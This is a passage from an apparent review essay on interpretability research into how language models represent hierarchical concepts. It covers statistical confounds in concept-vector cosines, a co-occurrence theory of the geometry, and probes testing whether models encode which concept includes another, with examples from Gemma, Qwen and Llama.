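Golechha and colleagues reply that the identity should still hold approximately. The cosine between two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.022 for Gemma. The cosine between a parent and its refinement varies by the same amount if the tokens are random and the lists are nested. They argue that only cosines clearly smaller than this would be worth explaining.

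For the vocabulary as a whole, whitening does force cosines of this size, whether or not anyone has trained the vectors. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) lists identities that hold exactly for any set of $N$ vectors $w_i$ whitened with their own mean and covariance. Their mean squared length is $d$, and their covariance is the identity matrix. From the covariance, the average squared dot product over all pairs is

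$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}(w_i^\top w_j)^2 = \mathrm{tr}(I_d) = d$$

A typical dot product is therefore about $\sqrt{d}$ and a typical squared length is $d$, so a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. High dimension alone explains why a typical pair of Gemma's whitened tokens is almost orthogonal.

However, this is an average over about 65 billion pairs, so it hardly restricts the cosines within a category. A category of 500 tokens accounts for about four in every million pairs. Those tokens could have cosines of 0.2 with one another, nine times the typical size, without noticeably changing the average.

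Averaging also magnifies small similarities. If $n$ unit vectors have an average cosine of $c$ with one another, the squared length of their mean is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)c$$

The $1/n$ term is what the tokens contribute individually, and the rest is what they have in common. For 500 tokens with a consistent cosine of 0.022, the common part is eleven times as large as the individual part. Every pair of tokens would look "almost orthogonal", yet the category's vector would consist mostly of a direction they share. With random vectors, positive and negative cosines cancel and no such direction emerges. Near-orthogonal tokens are therefore not enough to support the objection that category vectors are trivial, because the signs of the cosines matter as well as their size.

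### Why categories form polytopes

Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, by the polytope whose corners are the vectors for the alternatives. Under their theory, a natural set of $k$ alternatives forms a simplex, a shape whose $k$ corners span $k-1$ dimensions, the most that $k$ points can span. Three alternatives form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Their reason is that a model should be able to make any one alternative more likely without changing the odds between the others. If the vectors for three alternatives all lay on one line, moving along that line could not do this for each of them.

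Random points also form simplices. Three random points in space practically never fall on one line, and four practically never fall in one plane. In 2,048 dimensions, any set of up to 2,049 random points will practically always form a simplex. Golechha and colleagues add that a simplex with only a few corners has no volume in such a space, so another random vector has no chance of falling inside it. They cite a theorem of Bárány and Füredi to show that even with more categories than dimensions, the number needed to enclose a new vector would be enormous. Finding a simplex is therefore no evidence that a category is natural.

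Park answers that the paper contributes a definition of concept vectors with a length as well as a direction, and that polytopes follow from this definition. The theory also predicts more than the shape. If we project the tokens onto the space spanned by the differences between corners, all mammal words should land on one corner, all bird words on another, and words from outside the set at a single point. Park acknowledges that the tokens in the plots are somewhat dispersed.

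This stronger prediction could distinguish real categories from nonsense, but not in plots of the words that defined the corners, for the reason given above. The distance of the corners from the origin is more useful. The mean of 100 random whitened tokens has a length of about 4.5, a tenth that of a typical token. If the tokens had an average cosine of 0.1 with one another, their mean would be about three times as long. That fits the commenter's finding that random token sets gave smaller polytopes than animals did, provided the lists contained similar numbers of tokens, since averaging fewer random tokens gives a longer mean.

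### The cosine that pure noise produces

The same problem affects difference-of-means vectors, which researchers compute from activations instead of unembedding vectors. In the earlier test set of 1,000 items, with 100 dogs, 150 other mammals and 750 non-mammals, we can replace every activation with independent random noise, so that the network represents nothing, and compute the vectors for "dog" and "mammal" as before.

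Each vector is a weighted sum of the same 1,000 noise vectors. For a concept $A$ that covers a share $p_A$ of the $N$ items, the weight on item $i$ is

$$\frac{a_i - p_A}{N p_A(1-p_A)}$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the item falls under the concept and 0 otherwise. The weights are therefore the labels, shifted and rescaled. Because the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and about equally long, the cosine between the two concept vectors is close to the cosine between their weights, and that is the ordinary correlation between the labels. Here it is

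$$\frac{0.1 - 0.1\times 0.25}{\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9\times 0.25\times 0.75}} = 0.58$$

A cosine of 0.58 would be about 26 standard deviations from 0 for two independent random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Someone who used that baseline would report a very strong link between "dog" and "mammal" in a network that contains neither concept.

Neuroscientists have met this problem before. *Representational similarity analysis* compares a person's patterns of brain activity under different conditions of a task. *Representational structure or task structure* describes a task with 16 conditions in which each condition could be followed only by certain others. The brain data gave a table of similarities that resembled the structure of the task, but the same analysis of pure white noise gave a very similar table.

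The remedy is to estimate the two vectors on disjoint items, for instance by using one random half of the test set for "dog" and the other half for "mammal". The noise in the two vectors is then independent and is expected to contribute 0 to the cosine. Splitting the items does not remove the effect of the labels on a real signal. In the noiseless example, where the features were orthogonal, the cosine would still be about 0.88.

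The contrasts that solved that problem were dogs minus other mammals and other mammals minus non-mammals. The same 150 other mammals appear in both with opposite signs, so pure noise gives a cosine of −0.58. Researchers who use near misses to recover the true angle therefore need a separate group of them for each contrast. Otherwise, the noise could offset the signal and make two representations that point in similar directions look orthogonal.

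### What held-out tokens can settle

Held-out words score close to 1 in Gemma, which answers part of the objection. Nested lists cannot explain these scores, because a held-out word contributes nothing to the vector. High dimension cannot explain them either, because it would put an unfamiliar word near 0. It is therefore too strong to call the finding that WordNet categories have directions in Gemma "trivially true". The ablation plots do not contradict that finding, since they show the words used to compute the vectors.

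The test doesn't show how specific those directions are, because Park and colleagues compared held-out members with random words from the vocabulary, few of which are closely related non-members. A held-out mammal word might score well on the "mammal" vector because it names a mammal, because it names an animal, or just because it is an English noun for a physical thing. ChatGPT's nonsense lists, which consist mostly of such nouns, might also pass a weak version of the test. Scoring bird and fish words on the "mammal" vector would be more informative, as would scoring held-out words from one nonsense list on the vector for another.

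Held-out words also provide little evidence about the angle between a parent and its refinement, because that angle depends on two vectors and on the overlap between the lists behind them. Park and colleagues used independent 70% samples for this purpose, which reduce the overlap but do not remove it. Disjoint samples would give a sharper test. With a parent list twice as long as the child's, they would change the expected cosine for shuffled vectors from −0.24 to −0.58, making a value near 0 from the real vectors easier to distinguish from the shuffled result. Such a value would show that the words of a category share a direction strong enough to outweigh their individual differences.

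Even then, the direction could come from how often words occur together in text. Nava and Wyart applied the 70% test to Gemma's vectors and to vectors they built from a simple formula for how often related words occur together. In both cases, the cosines between parent and refinement were close to 0, but moved well away from 0 when the parents were shuffled.

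## The view that word co-occurrence produces the geometry

Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchical geometry is real and that models acquire it in training, but they dispute Park and colleagues' explanation. Park and colleagues derive the geometry from what concept vectors should be able to do, such as steer a model between birds and fish without steering it away from animals. Nava and Wyart instead use how often pairs of words appear near each other in text to derive it. If they are right, a model can acquire this geometry without any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

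### From word counts to vectors

Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of words $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$. If the two words were unrelated, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The normalised co-occurrence matrix records the departure from this:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is 0 when two words co-occur as often as chance predicts and 1 when they co-occur three times that often. All entries lie between −2 and 2.

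Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, learns only from such pairs. Nava and Wyart build on an earlier result that word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximately match the matrix $M^\star$. The axes of these vectors are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying it by the matrix only rescales it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The leading eigenvectors, which have the largest eigenvalues, account for most of the spread among the word vectors.

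Their main assumption is that co-occurrence depends only on how many steps separate two words in WordNet. They checked this on English Wikipedia, counting pairs of words up to 16 positions apart and giving more weight to closer pairs. The average entry fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps $d$:

$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

This gives 0.57 for a parent and child and 0.17 for words two steps apart. Individual pairs vary around the average, and the main theory leaves out this variation.

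### Seven words in a tree

Their example is a small tree. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Applying the fitted curve to the distances in this tree gives these leading eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | Organism | Plant | Flower, tree | Animal | Bird, fish | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.28, 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.28, 0.28 | general words from specific ones, weakly |
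| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.39, 0.39 | −0.45 | −0.39, −0.39 | plants from animals |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0 | 0, 0 | flower from tree |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | bird from fish |

These shapes follow from symmetry. Swapping "flower" and "tree" changes no distance, so it leaves the matrix unchanged. We can therefore choose each eigenvector so that the swap either leaves it unchanged or reverses its sign. If the sign reverses, every word that stays in place must have the value 0, because no other number equals its own negative. The only such eigenvector gives "flower" and "tree" opposite values. The same argument gives the eigenvector that contrasts "bird" with "fish".

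In the remaining five eigenvectors, "flower" and "tree" have equal values, as do "bird" and "fish". Swapping the whole plant and animal branches reverses the sign of two of the five, so in those two "organism" has the value 0 and the two branches have opposite values. The other three can vary only with depth.

The decay of co-occurrence then determines the order of the eigenvectors. Every entry of the matrix is positive, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has the same sign throughout. The plant–animal split comes next because more words contribute to it. The contrast between the words "plant" and "animal" alone contributes $f(0) - f(2) = 1.80$, the same as the contrast between "flower" and "tree". The four words below them raise the total to 2.71, since each is closer to its own branch than to the other. Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits also come before fine ones in deeper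 trees and in trees with more than two branches per node.

Real data should show the finer splits less cleanly. The third and fourth eigenvalues are equal, so any mixture of the two splits is also an eigenvector. The fifth eigenvector, which depends only on depth, has an eigenvalue of 1.73, so a little noise could mix it in too.

### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma 2B and could be matched to a single WordNet meaning. They built word2vec-style vectors from the top 2,048 positive eigenvectors of the Wikipedia matrix for these nouns, a number that matches Gemma's dimension. For Gemma, they used the whitened unembedding vectors.

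They then sampled binary trees of 15 words from WordNet. Only 21 root words had enough descendants, and each supplied up to 5,000 trees. For each tree, they compared the space spanned by the top $k$ eigenvectors in the data with the space that the fitted curve predicts. Identical spaces score 1, and a random space scores $k/15$ on average, which is 0.27 when $k = 4$.

In both word2vec and Gemma, the alignment was well above the level for vectors shuffled across the vocabulary. It also exceeded a stricter baseline, which kept the 15 vectors of each tree but shuffled their positions within it. Trees of seven words allowed 144 roots, and the alignment exceeded the stricter baseline for most of them. The number of samples overstates the evidence somewhat, because trees under the same root share many words.

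Alignment was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama-3.2-1B, though still above the baselines. The theory therefore fits a model's output vocabulary better than it fits the activations that most probing studies use.

Gemma is a transformer and does not learn from word pairs as word2vec does, and Nava and Wyart leave the training of transformers as an open problem. Other work brings the theory closer to models like Gemma. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), training on next-token prediction also produces vectors determined by a co-occurrence matrix, in this case between contexts and next tokens, and models learn broad categories before fine ones. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) had already derived linear concept directions from next-token prediction and gradient descent,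 though for yes-or-no concepts rather than hierarchies.

### The same right angle without a language model

Nava and Wyart built vectors from word co-occurrence alone. These vectors also passed Park and colleagues' parent–child test with true parents but not with random ones, though their results were more scattered than Gemma's.

The seven-word tree shows why the right angle appears. Let each concept's vector be the mean over its own word and all the words below it. The two branches are interchangeable, so plant words and animal words have the same average score on the "organism" vector. A right angle between parent and refinement requires these equal scores. The only deviation comes from the word "organism" itself, which makes the cosine −0.02 instead of 0.

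This test still depends on WordNet, because Nava and Wyart computed the vectors by applying the fitted curve to WordNet distances, not from the raw word counts. WordNet supplied the tree, and Wikipedia supplied only the height and steepness of the curve. The result shows that near-orthogonality follows if co-occurrence falls with distance. Random parents are a weak control here too, because they break the nesting. The eigenvector test on word2vec is better evidence because it uses the actual counts.

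### Why this is not the claim that the geometry is an artefact

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* attributes the right angle to high dimension. If that is correct, nonsense categories should look like real ones. Nava and Wyart's theory implies that the two should have different eigenvalues. For seven unrelated words, the matrix's off-diagonal entries are near 0, so all seven eigenvalues are about 1.97 and no direction stands out. For the organism tree, the eigenvalues range from 1.06 to 3.47. Nested word lists cannot cause this spread, because the eigenvector test represents each node by the vector for a single word, such as "plant", not by an average over plants.

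I would not conclude from this that the vectors encode entailment.

The fitted curve depends only on the number of steps between two words, so it gives "flower" and "organism" the same expected similarity as "flower" and "tree", even though the first pair is an entailment and the second is a pair of alternatives. The matrix is also symmetric, so "dog, mammal" and "mammal, dog" share one entry. Likewise, Gangloff finds that word statistics for mathematical concepts reflect how far apart two concepts are but not which includes the other.

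Removing every text that mentions both "dog" and "mammal" would not rule out word statistics as the source of the geometry, because third words could still link the two. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, ran a similar test on the months, which form a circle in many models. They deleted all the entries for pairs of months from a Wikipedia co-occurrence matrix of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carried enough information to restore it.

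Some evidence from activations is harder to explain by word co-occurrence alone. Hu and colleagues report that different models agree on how concepts relate to one another, that co-occurrence does not fully account for this agreement, and that scrambling the context destroys it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* tested its maps from child to parent on branches of the hierarchy left out of training. The maps picked the right parent 74% to 84% of the time across four models, against less than 2% when the parent labels were shuffled. Editing activations along the maps' directions made Llama 3.1 8B favour the intended new parent in 56% of cases, against 0.1% for random directions of the same size. The model may still have learned from co-occurrence that Tokyo is in Japan, but the edits show that it uses the information. This is compatible with Nava and Wyart's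 view that the geometry may be useful even if its usefulness did not cause it.

### Hierarchies stated in the prompt

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, study relations that are invented in the prompt and so appear in no corpus. One prompt redefines the calendar so that, for example, Monday follows Wednesday. Another arranges ordinary nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair" in a family tree, with the parent of each named. The prompt then includes a question about one of the words or just a mention of it.

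David and Fomin record the activation at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the network, and average it over many such queries to get one vector per word. Their score is the rank correlation between distances among these vectors and distances in the stated structure.

For scrambled weekdays, Gemma-31B scored 0.87 on the stated order and −0.03 on the usual one, and Qwen-27B scored 0.67 and −0.01. Smaller models were less consistent. Qwen-9B scored 0.10 on the stated order and 0.44 on the usual one. For trees of seven arbitrary nouns, distances followed differences in depth with scores of 0.92 for Gemma-31B and 0.89 for Qwen-27B. For trees of 31 nouns, the scores fell to 0.73 and 0.63. The weekdays formed a ring when the prompt described a cycle and layers when it described a tree.

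David and Fomin also replaced the activation of the day in the question with that of another day. Gemma-31B then answered every time with the replacement day's successor in whichever order the prompt used. They ran this test on cyclic orders, not trees, so it is not evidence that models use a stated hierarchy.

Corpus statistics cannot explain which structure appears. David and Fomin assigned the nouns to places in the tree at random, and in all 12 comparisons two nouns were closer when they were siblings than when they were not. This does not refute Nava and Wyart, whose theory concerns unembedding vectors, which are the same for every prompt. When the prompt scrambled the calendar, the activation at the day's own token still reflected the usual order, and the stated order replaced it only towards the end of the sentence. Word statistics could therefore account for the default arrangement,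 which the prompt then overrides.

Statistics of the prompt itself are a more serious alternative. When a model reads a long random walk on a grid of words, its activations come to resemble the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes this to attention heads that mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, which in a walk is always a neighbour on the grid. One round of this mixing turned random vectors into a recognisable grid. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) finds that local copying does not fully explain the geometry, because a model that reads a mixture of walks on two graphs represents both graphs at once in orthogonal subspaces.

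Mixing does not easily explain David and Fomin's results. In Gemma-31B, the first and last days of a list were 2.1 times as far apart as typical neighbours. Naming the two days together barely changed this ratio (2.2), but stating that one follows the other reduced it to 1.1. Mixing should pull parent and child together in the trees, since the prompt names them side by side, but David and Fomin found that these pairs were the farthest apart. In Nava and Wyart's theory, they are the closest.

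The depth scores are weaker evidence of a hierarchy than they look. In a tree of 31 nouns, 15 are parents and 16 are not. Vectors that only separated the nouns described as parents in the prompt from the rest would score about 0.65 against differences in depth, close to the 0.73 and 0.63 that David and Fomin report. For seven nouns, the same split would score 0.79. The distances among the lowest nouns are more informative, because these nouns all have the same depth and none is a parent. These distances grew with the distance to a common ancestor, but some of the closeness between siblings disappeared when they were listed apart in the prompt.

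## Whether concept vectors show which concept includes the other

The cosine similarity between two concept vectors is the same in either order, so it can't show which concept is more general. It is the same from "dog" to "mammal" as from "mammal" to "dog", although only "dog" entails the other. Closeness is therefore weak evidence that a model represents an entailment. Stronger evidence would be something in the representations that marks which concept is more general.

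Gangloff ran this test on mathematics, where definitions determine which concept includes which. For example, every field is a ring, but some rings, such as the integers, are not fields, regardless of how people write about them.

### A graph of mathematical definitions

The study covers 201 concepts, of which 101 are structures, such as "group", "ring", "tree" and "metric space". The rest are techniques, constructions, theorems, properties such as associativity, and 18 particular objects such as the integers. Gangloff linked the structures in an inclusion graph. An arrow runs from a structure to a more general one that covers all its instances, unless a chain of other arrows already implies it. A structure's ancestors are the structures reachable from it by following arrows. The distance between two structures is the number of arrows on the shortest path between them, ignoring the arrows'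 direction.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. Although instructed not to name the concept, it did so in 38% of them. After filtering, each concept had between 35 and 90 texts. Gangloff then ran these texts through four other models. Three were trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 (versions of Qwen with 7 and 32 billion parameters and of Llama with 8 billion), and the fourth was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Gangloff used the activation at each text's last token.

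Researchers often validate concept vectors by checking that they steer the model's output, but that check worked poorly here. On prompts unrelated to the concept, a judge model did not distinguish steered from unsteered text, although it detected a single sentence about the concept when Gangloff inserted one. The definitions offer a test that does not depend on steering.

### The same ratio in both orders

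Gangloff's measure asks how strongly texts about a concept $c$ score on the vector for another concept $c'$, compared with texts about $c'$ itself:

$$r(c \to c') \approx \frac{v_c^\top v_{c'}}{\|v_{c'}\|^2}$$

The exact denominator uses each text's score on a vector computed without that text. The ratio is 1 if texts about $c$ score as high on $c'$ as texts about $c'$ do, and 0 if they score like the average text. A text about fields is also about rings, but the reverse need not hold, so the ratio should be higher from "field" to "ring" than from "ring" to "field". Directionality is the share of ancestor pairs for which the ratio is higher from the specific concept to the general one than in the other direction, with 0.5 expected by chance.

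The ratio has the same numerator in both orders. When that numerator is positive, the test compares only the estimated lengths of the two vectors, and a pair passes if the general concept's vector is shorter. Pairs with the geometry that Park and colleagues propose would always pass. For example, if the vector for "mammal" is $p$ and the vector for "dog" is $p + c$, with $p$ and $c$ orthogonal and of length 1, the ratio is 1 from "dog" to "mammal" and 0.5 in the other direction.

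A pass would still have been hard to interpret, because texts about a general concept may be more varied, and the mean of varied activations tends to be shorter. *More than just Frequency?* (2021) uses similarly simple rules as baselines for ordinary words. One rule picks the rarer word of a pair as the more specific, and another picks the longer word. Rules like these can get the direction right without any information about whether the two words are related.

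The other measure, containment, is whether a concept's texts score higher on its ancestors than on unrelated structures. Distance confounds this comparison because most unrelated structures are far away in the graph. When Gangloff compared direct parents with unrelated structures in general, the parents had the higher ratio about 90% of the time in all four models, but this may reflect their closeness rather than a hierarchy. The containment AUC therefore compares ancestors only with unrelated structures at the same distance, starting at three steps. This excludes direct parents, because no unrelated structure is one step away.

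The results below, with 95% intervals, cover 97 structures and 520 ancestor pairs at layer 16.

| Measure | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Qwen-32B | R1-Llama-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment AUC | 0.55 (0.43–0.66) | 0.50 (0.38–0.63) | 0.51 (0.39–0.64) | 0.52 (0.41–0.64) | 0.50 (0.39–0.62) |
| Directionality | 0.56 (0.47–0.65) | 0.57 (0.48–0.66) | 0.57 (0.49–0.65) | 0.54 (0.45–0.62) | 0.47 (0.38–0.58) |

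Across the three layers that Gangloff tried, containment ranged from 0.49 to 0.55 and directionality from 0.54 to 0.59, and every interval included chance. The vectors do reflect distance. In R1-Qwen-7B, the mean ratio for ancestors fell from 0.42 at three steps to 0.34 at four and 0.26 at five. Unrelated structures showed a similar decline, from 0.37 to 0.22 and then 0.18.

These intervals are wide enough to allow for a modest effect. The ancestors' mean ratio was a little higher at each of those distances, and directionality was slightly above one half in all four models. The agreement between models adds little evidence because they were all given the same texts. The vectors are also noisy. The inclusion results use last-token activations, which separate concepts with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for activations averaged over all the tokens of a text. The data do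 exclude a strong effect, such as the near-perfect directionality that the orthogonal geometry predicts.

The last column of the table comes from a word-statistics baseline. Gangloff weighted the counts of words and adjacent word pairs in each text, reduced them to 512 dimensions and built concept vectors from the result. These vectors showed the same decline with distance and also failed to detect inclusion. Gangloff then used linear regression to remove the part of the models' ratios that the word-statistics ratios could predict. The remainder no longer fell with distance, except in one model at one layer, where the regression explained almost nothing. This fits the theory that word co-occurrence produces the geometry.

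Gangloff got similar results from Wikipedia articles, and from the original texts after dropping those that named an ancestor. The vectors also did not combine the way definitions do. A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, and a division ring is, roughly, a ring with the same requirement. If adding this requirement always moved the vector in the same direction, the difference between the group and monoid vectors would have a cosine near 1 with the difference between the division ring and ring vectors. For pairs that add the same requirement, the mean cosine was 0.03 to 0.06, compared with 0.17 for word statistics.

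A relation that holds by definition does not automatically show up in concept vectors. The entailment confound is a risk when the labels or word lists for two concepts are nested. Here each concept has separate texts, and nothing in the procedure forces the vector for "field" to contain the vector for "ring".

### Near misses

It would be natural to conclude that these models have not learned which structures include which. Gangloff's next experiment shows why that doesn't follow.

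The experiment tests whether a model can tell which objects are instances of a structure. The informative cases are again near misses, such as the symmetric group $S_3$, which consists of the six ways to reorder three items. It is a group but not an abelian one, because the result of two reorderings can depend on which is done first.

Gangloff wrote 2,604 statements of the form "x is a c" or "x is not a c", including 264 near misses, and trained a linear probe to predict from the last token whether a statement is true. Gangloff tested the probe on each structure after training it only on statements about other structures. The probe therefore could not rely on a memorised list of abelian groups, and had to pick up something that true statements about different structures have in common. This connects the result to work on truth directions.

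The probe separated true members from near misses with an AUROC of about 0.85 for R1-Qwen-7B and 0.98 for R1-Qwen-32B. Gangloff also built six minimal contrasts, each with a structure and two instances of its parent, only one of which belongs to the structure. For "abelian group", for example, the two instances are the integers, which belong, and $S_3$, which does not. Varying the phrasing gave 72 comparisons. The probe got 66 or 68 right for the smaller model, depending on the layer, and all 72 for the larger one.

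A probe could do fairly well by learning that some objects belong to many structures and others to few. Gangloff found that the AUROC was still 0.90 to 0.98 among statements about a single object, where such knowledge is useless. It fell to between 0.41 and 0.43 when Gangloff averaged out the information about the structure and kept the information about the object. The probe therefore depends on the combination of object and structure.

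The same probe trained on word counts reached only 0.58 with one object held out and 0.20 with one structure held out. This is a weak baseline because a linear probe on word counts can only add separate contributions from "$S_3$" and "abelian", whereas the truth of the statement depends on how they combine. The probe also learns nothing about the name of a structure that is missing from its training set. The low scores rule out a shortcut in the wording of the test, but the model could still have learned these facts from word patterns in its own training data, which contains plenty of sentences about $S_3$ not being abelian.

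This experiment and the one on the graph also test different things. Gangloff concludes that the model represents which concept includes the other, even though concept vectors miss this. But the probe tests whether an object belongs to a structure, not whether one structure includes another. None of the statements has the form "every field is a ring" or "every ring is a field". The conclusion is still plausible, because membership is also asymmetric and near misses require the model to distinguish a structure from its parent. A direct test would use statements about pairs of structures, in both orders.

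Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried something similar on everyday categories in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They asked four models questions such as whether robins are "daxable" given that birds are. The made-up word prevents the models from relying on known facts about robins. They then searched for a part of the activations that carries the information that one noun is a kind of the other. To test a candidate, they copied that part from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

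It did so in 80% to 85% of cases on a balanced test set. On a harder set, which contained similar non-members (a bee, for "bird") and dissimilar members, the figure fell to between 63% and 67%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category membership and similarity are entangled in these models. The size of the drop depends on how similarity is measured. These figures use a measure fitted to human judgments of which object is the odd one out. With a measure based on the contexts in which word senses appear, the drop was only about three to five percentage points. The questions always run from the category to the member, so the experiment tests whether the models exclude similar non-members, but not whether they distinguish which concept includes the other.

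### Why the ordinary vector fails, and what a different contrast recovers

Gangloff scored the same mathematical objects on the ordinary concept vectors. Averaged over structures, the AUROC for separating instances from other objects of the same family was between 0.44 and 0.67, no better than word statistics. On texts about the objects, the vectors got at most two of the six minimal contrasts right.

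In one failure, texts about $S_3$ scored higher on "abelian group" than texts about the integers, although the integers are an abelian group and $S_3$ is not. According to Gangloff, people usually meet $S_3$ as their first non-commutative group, so writing about it tends to discuss commutativity. Negation also had little effect. "The integers are not a field" scored about the same as "the integers are a field". The vectors measure what a text is about, which may be close enough for an emotion, since a text about anger is usually an angry text. But a text can be about a mathematical property because the object it describes lacks that property.

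A different method works better. Gangloff asked questions such as "Is $S_3$ an abelian group?" and took the activation at the object's name, before the model had read the name of the structure. Gangloff then subtracted the mean activation for objects that don't belong to the structure from the mean for objects that do, and called the result the question direction. It separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 on questions about held-out objects, and 0.73 to 0.89 on the texts about the objects, which never name the structures.

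Gangloff infers that the problem comes from the choices made in building the ordinary vector, not from averaging itself. That seems right, but the new recipe changes the texts, the token position and the contrast at once, so it is unclear which change matters most. Unlike the ordinary recipe, it also uses labels for which objects belong to the structure. The question direction recovers much of the distinction between members and non-members, but on the texts about the objects it got no more than two of the six minimal contrasts right, so there is no good evidence that it handles the hardest cases.

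*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* also finds that results depend on the method. For Llama 3.1 8B, using the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector identified the correct parent 40% of the time, while the learned map from child to parent did so 75% of the time on the same data. Editing activations with the learned directions also had effects further up the hierarchy. In one example, an edit changed the parent of the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia as the city's wider regions, although the edit concerned only the country. Across the places tested, such changes reached the third level in 63% of cases. However, the prompts in these experiments, such as "Tokyo is part of", already specify the direction from child to parent. The results therefore show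 that the model uses the hierarchy when prompted, but don't establish that its vectors mark which concept is more general.

Gangloff's evidence has other limits. The largest model has 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the probe and question experiments use only the two Qwen-based models. Most of the texts are generated, and the statements follow templates. Eighteen objects and six minimal contrasts are few for supporting general claims about membership. The negative results for concept vectors cover only one method of computing them in one domain, and Gangloff suggests texts about emotions may give different results.

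### Direction between ordinary words

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether linear probes on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B can tell which of two WordNet words is the parent concept and which is the child. They used 1,000 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms and the two directions of the parent–child relation (hypernymy and hyponymy), plus 1,000 random pairs. They put the pairs into neutral sentences such as "A and B are connected", averaged the activations over each sentence and trained the probes to name the relation. No word in the test set appeared in the training set.

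The direction test swapped the two words in each pair and the correct answer, so that a hypernymy pair became a hyponymy pair. In Llama, the swap reduced accuracy from 0.88 to 0.81 on the original hypernymy pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 on the original hyponymy pairs. Accuracy on random pairs stayed at 0.91. The drops were similar in the two smaller models, at 0.08 to 0.09 for the original hypernymy pairs and 0.24 to 0.29 for the original hyponymy pairs.

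The accuracies after the swap are more informative than the drops. A probe that ignored word order would give the same answer before and after the swap, so if it got 88% of the original pairs right, it could get at most 12% of the swapped pairs right. Diera and Scherp note that the best layer often differs between the two tests, but accuracies of 81% and 65% are still hard to explain unless the activations carry information about order.

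Diera and Scherp take the unequal drops as a sign that models favour hypernymy over hyponymy. The labels also allow the opposite reading, because swapping the words of a hyponymy pair makes hypernymy the correct answer. The fall to 0.65 is therefore a failure to recognise hypernymy. The probe may lean towards answering "hyponymy", or the two sets of word pairs may differ in difficulty.

Diera and Scherp also looked for SAE latents that carry each relation. In Llama, setting the selected latents to zero changed the probe's answer for 35% of hypernymy examples and 41% of hyponymy examples. Zeroing random sets of latents had less than a tenth of the effect. This is a weak control, because they selected the latents with the largest weights in the probe and then measured the effect on the probe. They say their causal claims cover only the probe, not the model's output.

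Their main controls are random pairs, random latents and separate vocabularies for training and testing. They report no baseline based on word frequency or word statistics, so they don't rule out an old problem. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on "dog, animal", "cat, animal" and "cow, animal", which may learn only that "animal" is a typical parent and then accept any word paired with it. Separate vocabularies prevent the classifier from memorising "animal" itself, but *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) suggests that classifiers may instead learn which regions of the vector space contain typical parents. After training on "device", a classifier would then treat "appliance" as a likely parent too. A probe that detects general words and their position in the sentence could pass the swap test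 without representing any relation between the two words. Random pairs don't expose this, because they rarely combine a specific word with an unrelated general one, such as "dog" and "vehicle".

A stricter test gives a much weaker result. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, took nouns from different sentences, excluded pairs that occur in the same sentence and kept the training and test vocabularies separate. Their probe scores a pair of activations $e_w$ and $e_v$ for a relation $r$ as

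$$e_w^\top W_r\, e_v$$

where $W_r$ is a learned matrix. Unlike a cosine, this score can change when the two words trade places. A pair counts as correct only if the probe names the right relation in both orders. From each score, Cao and colleagues subtract the score of the same probe trained on random vectors.

The best result was 0.18, for hypernymy in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Before the subtraction it was 0.25, so the probe got both orders right for only a quarter of the pairs. Static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, scored 0.06 after the subtraction. The language model carries some extra information about direction, but this probe can recover little of it.

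Several differences could explain the gap between 0.18 and the accuracies that Diera and Scherp report, including the larger number of relations and the use of the final layer. The most interesting difference is that Diera and Scherp put both words into one sentence, so the activations they probed could reflect the model's processing of the pair, while Cao and colleagues combined activations from sentences that each contained only one of the words. Similarly, Gangloff's probe succeeds on statements that name both the object and the structure, but vectors from separate texts fail. A model may compute which concept includes the other when it processes the two together, without storing the answer in the angle or relative length of two separate vectors.

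## Whether obeying the rules of negation identifies a representation of truth

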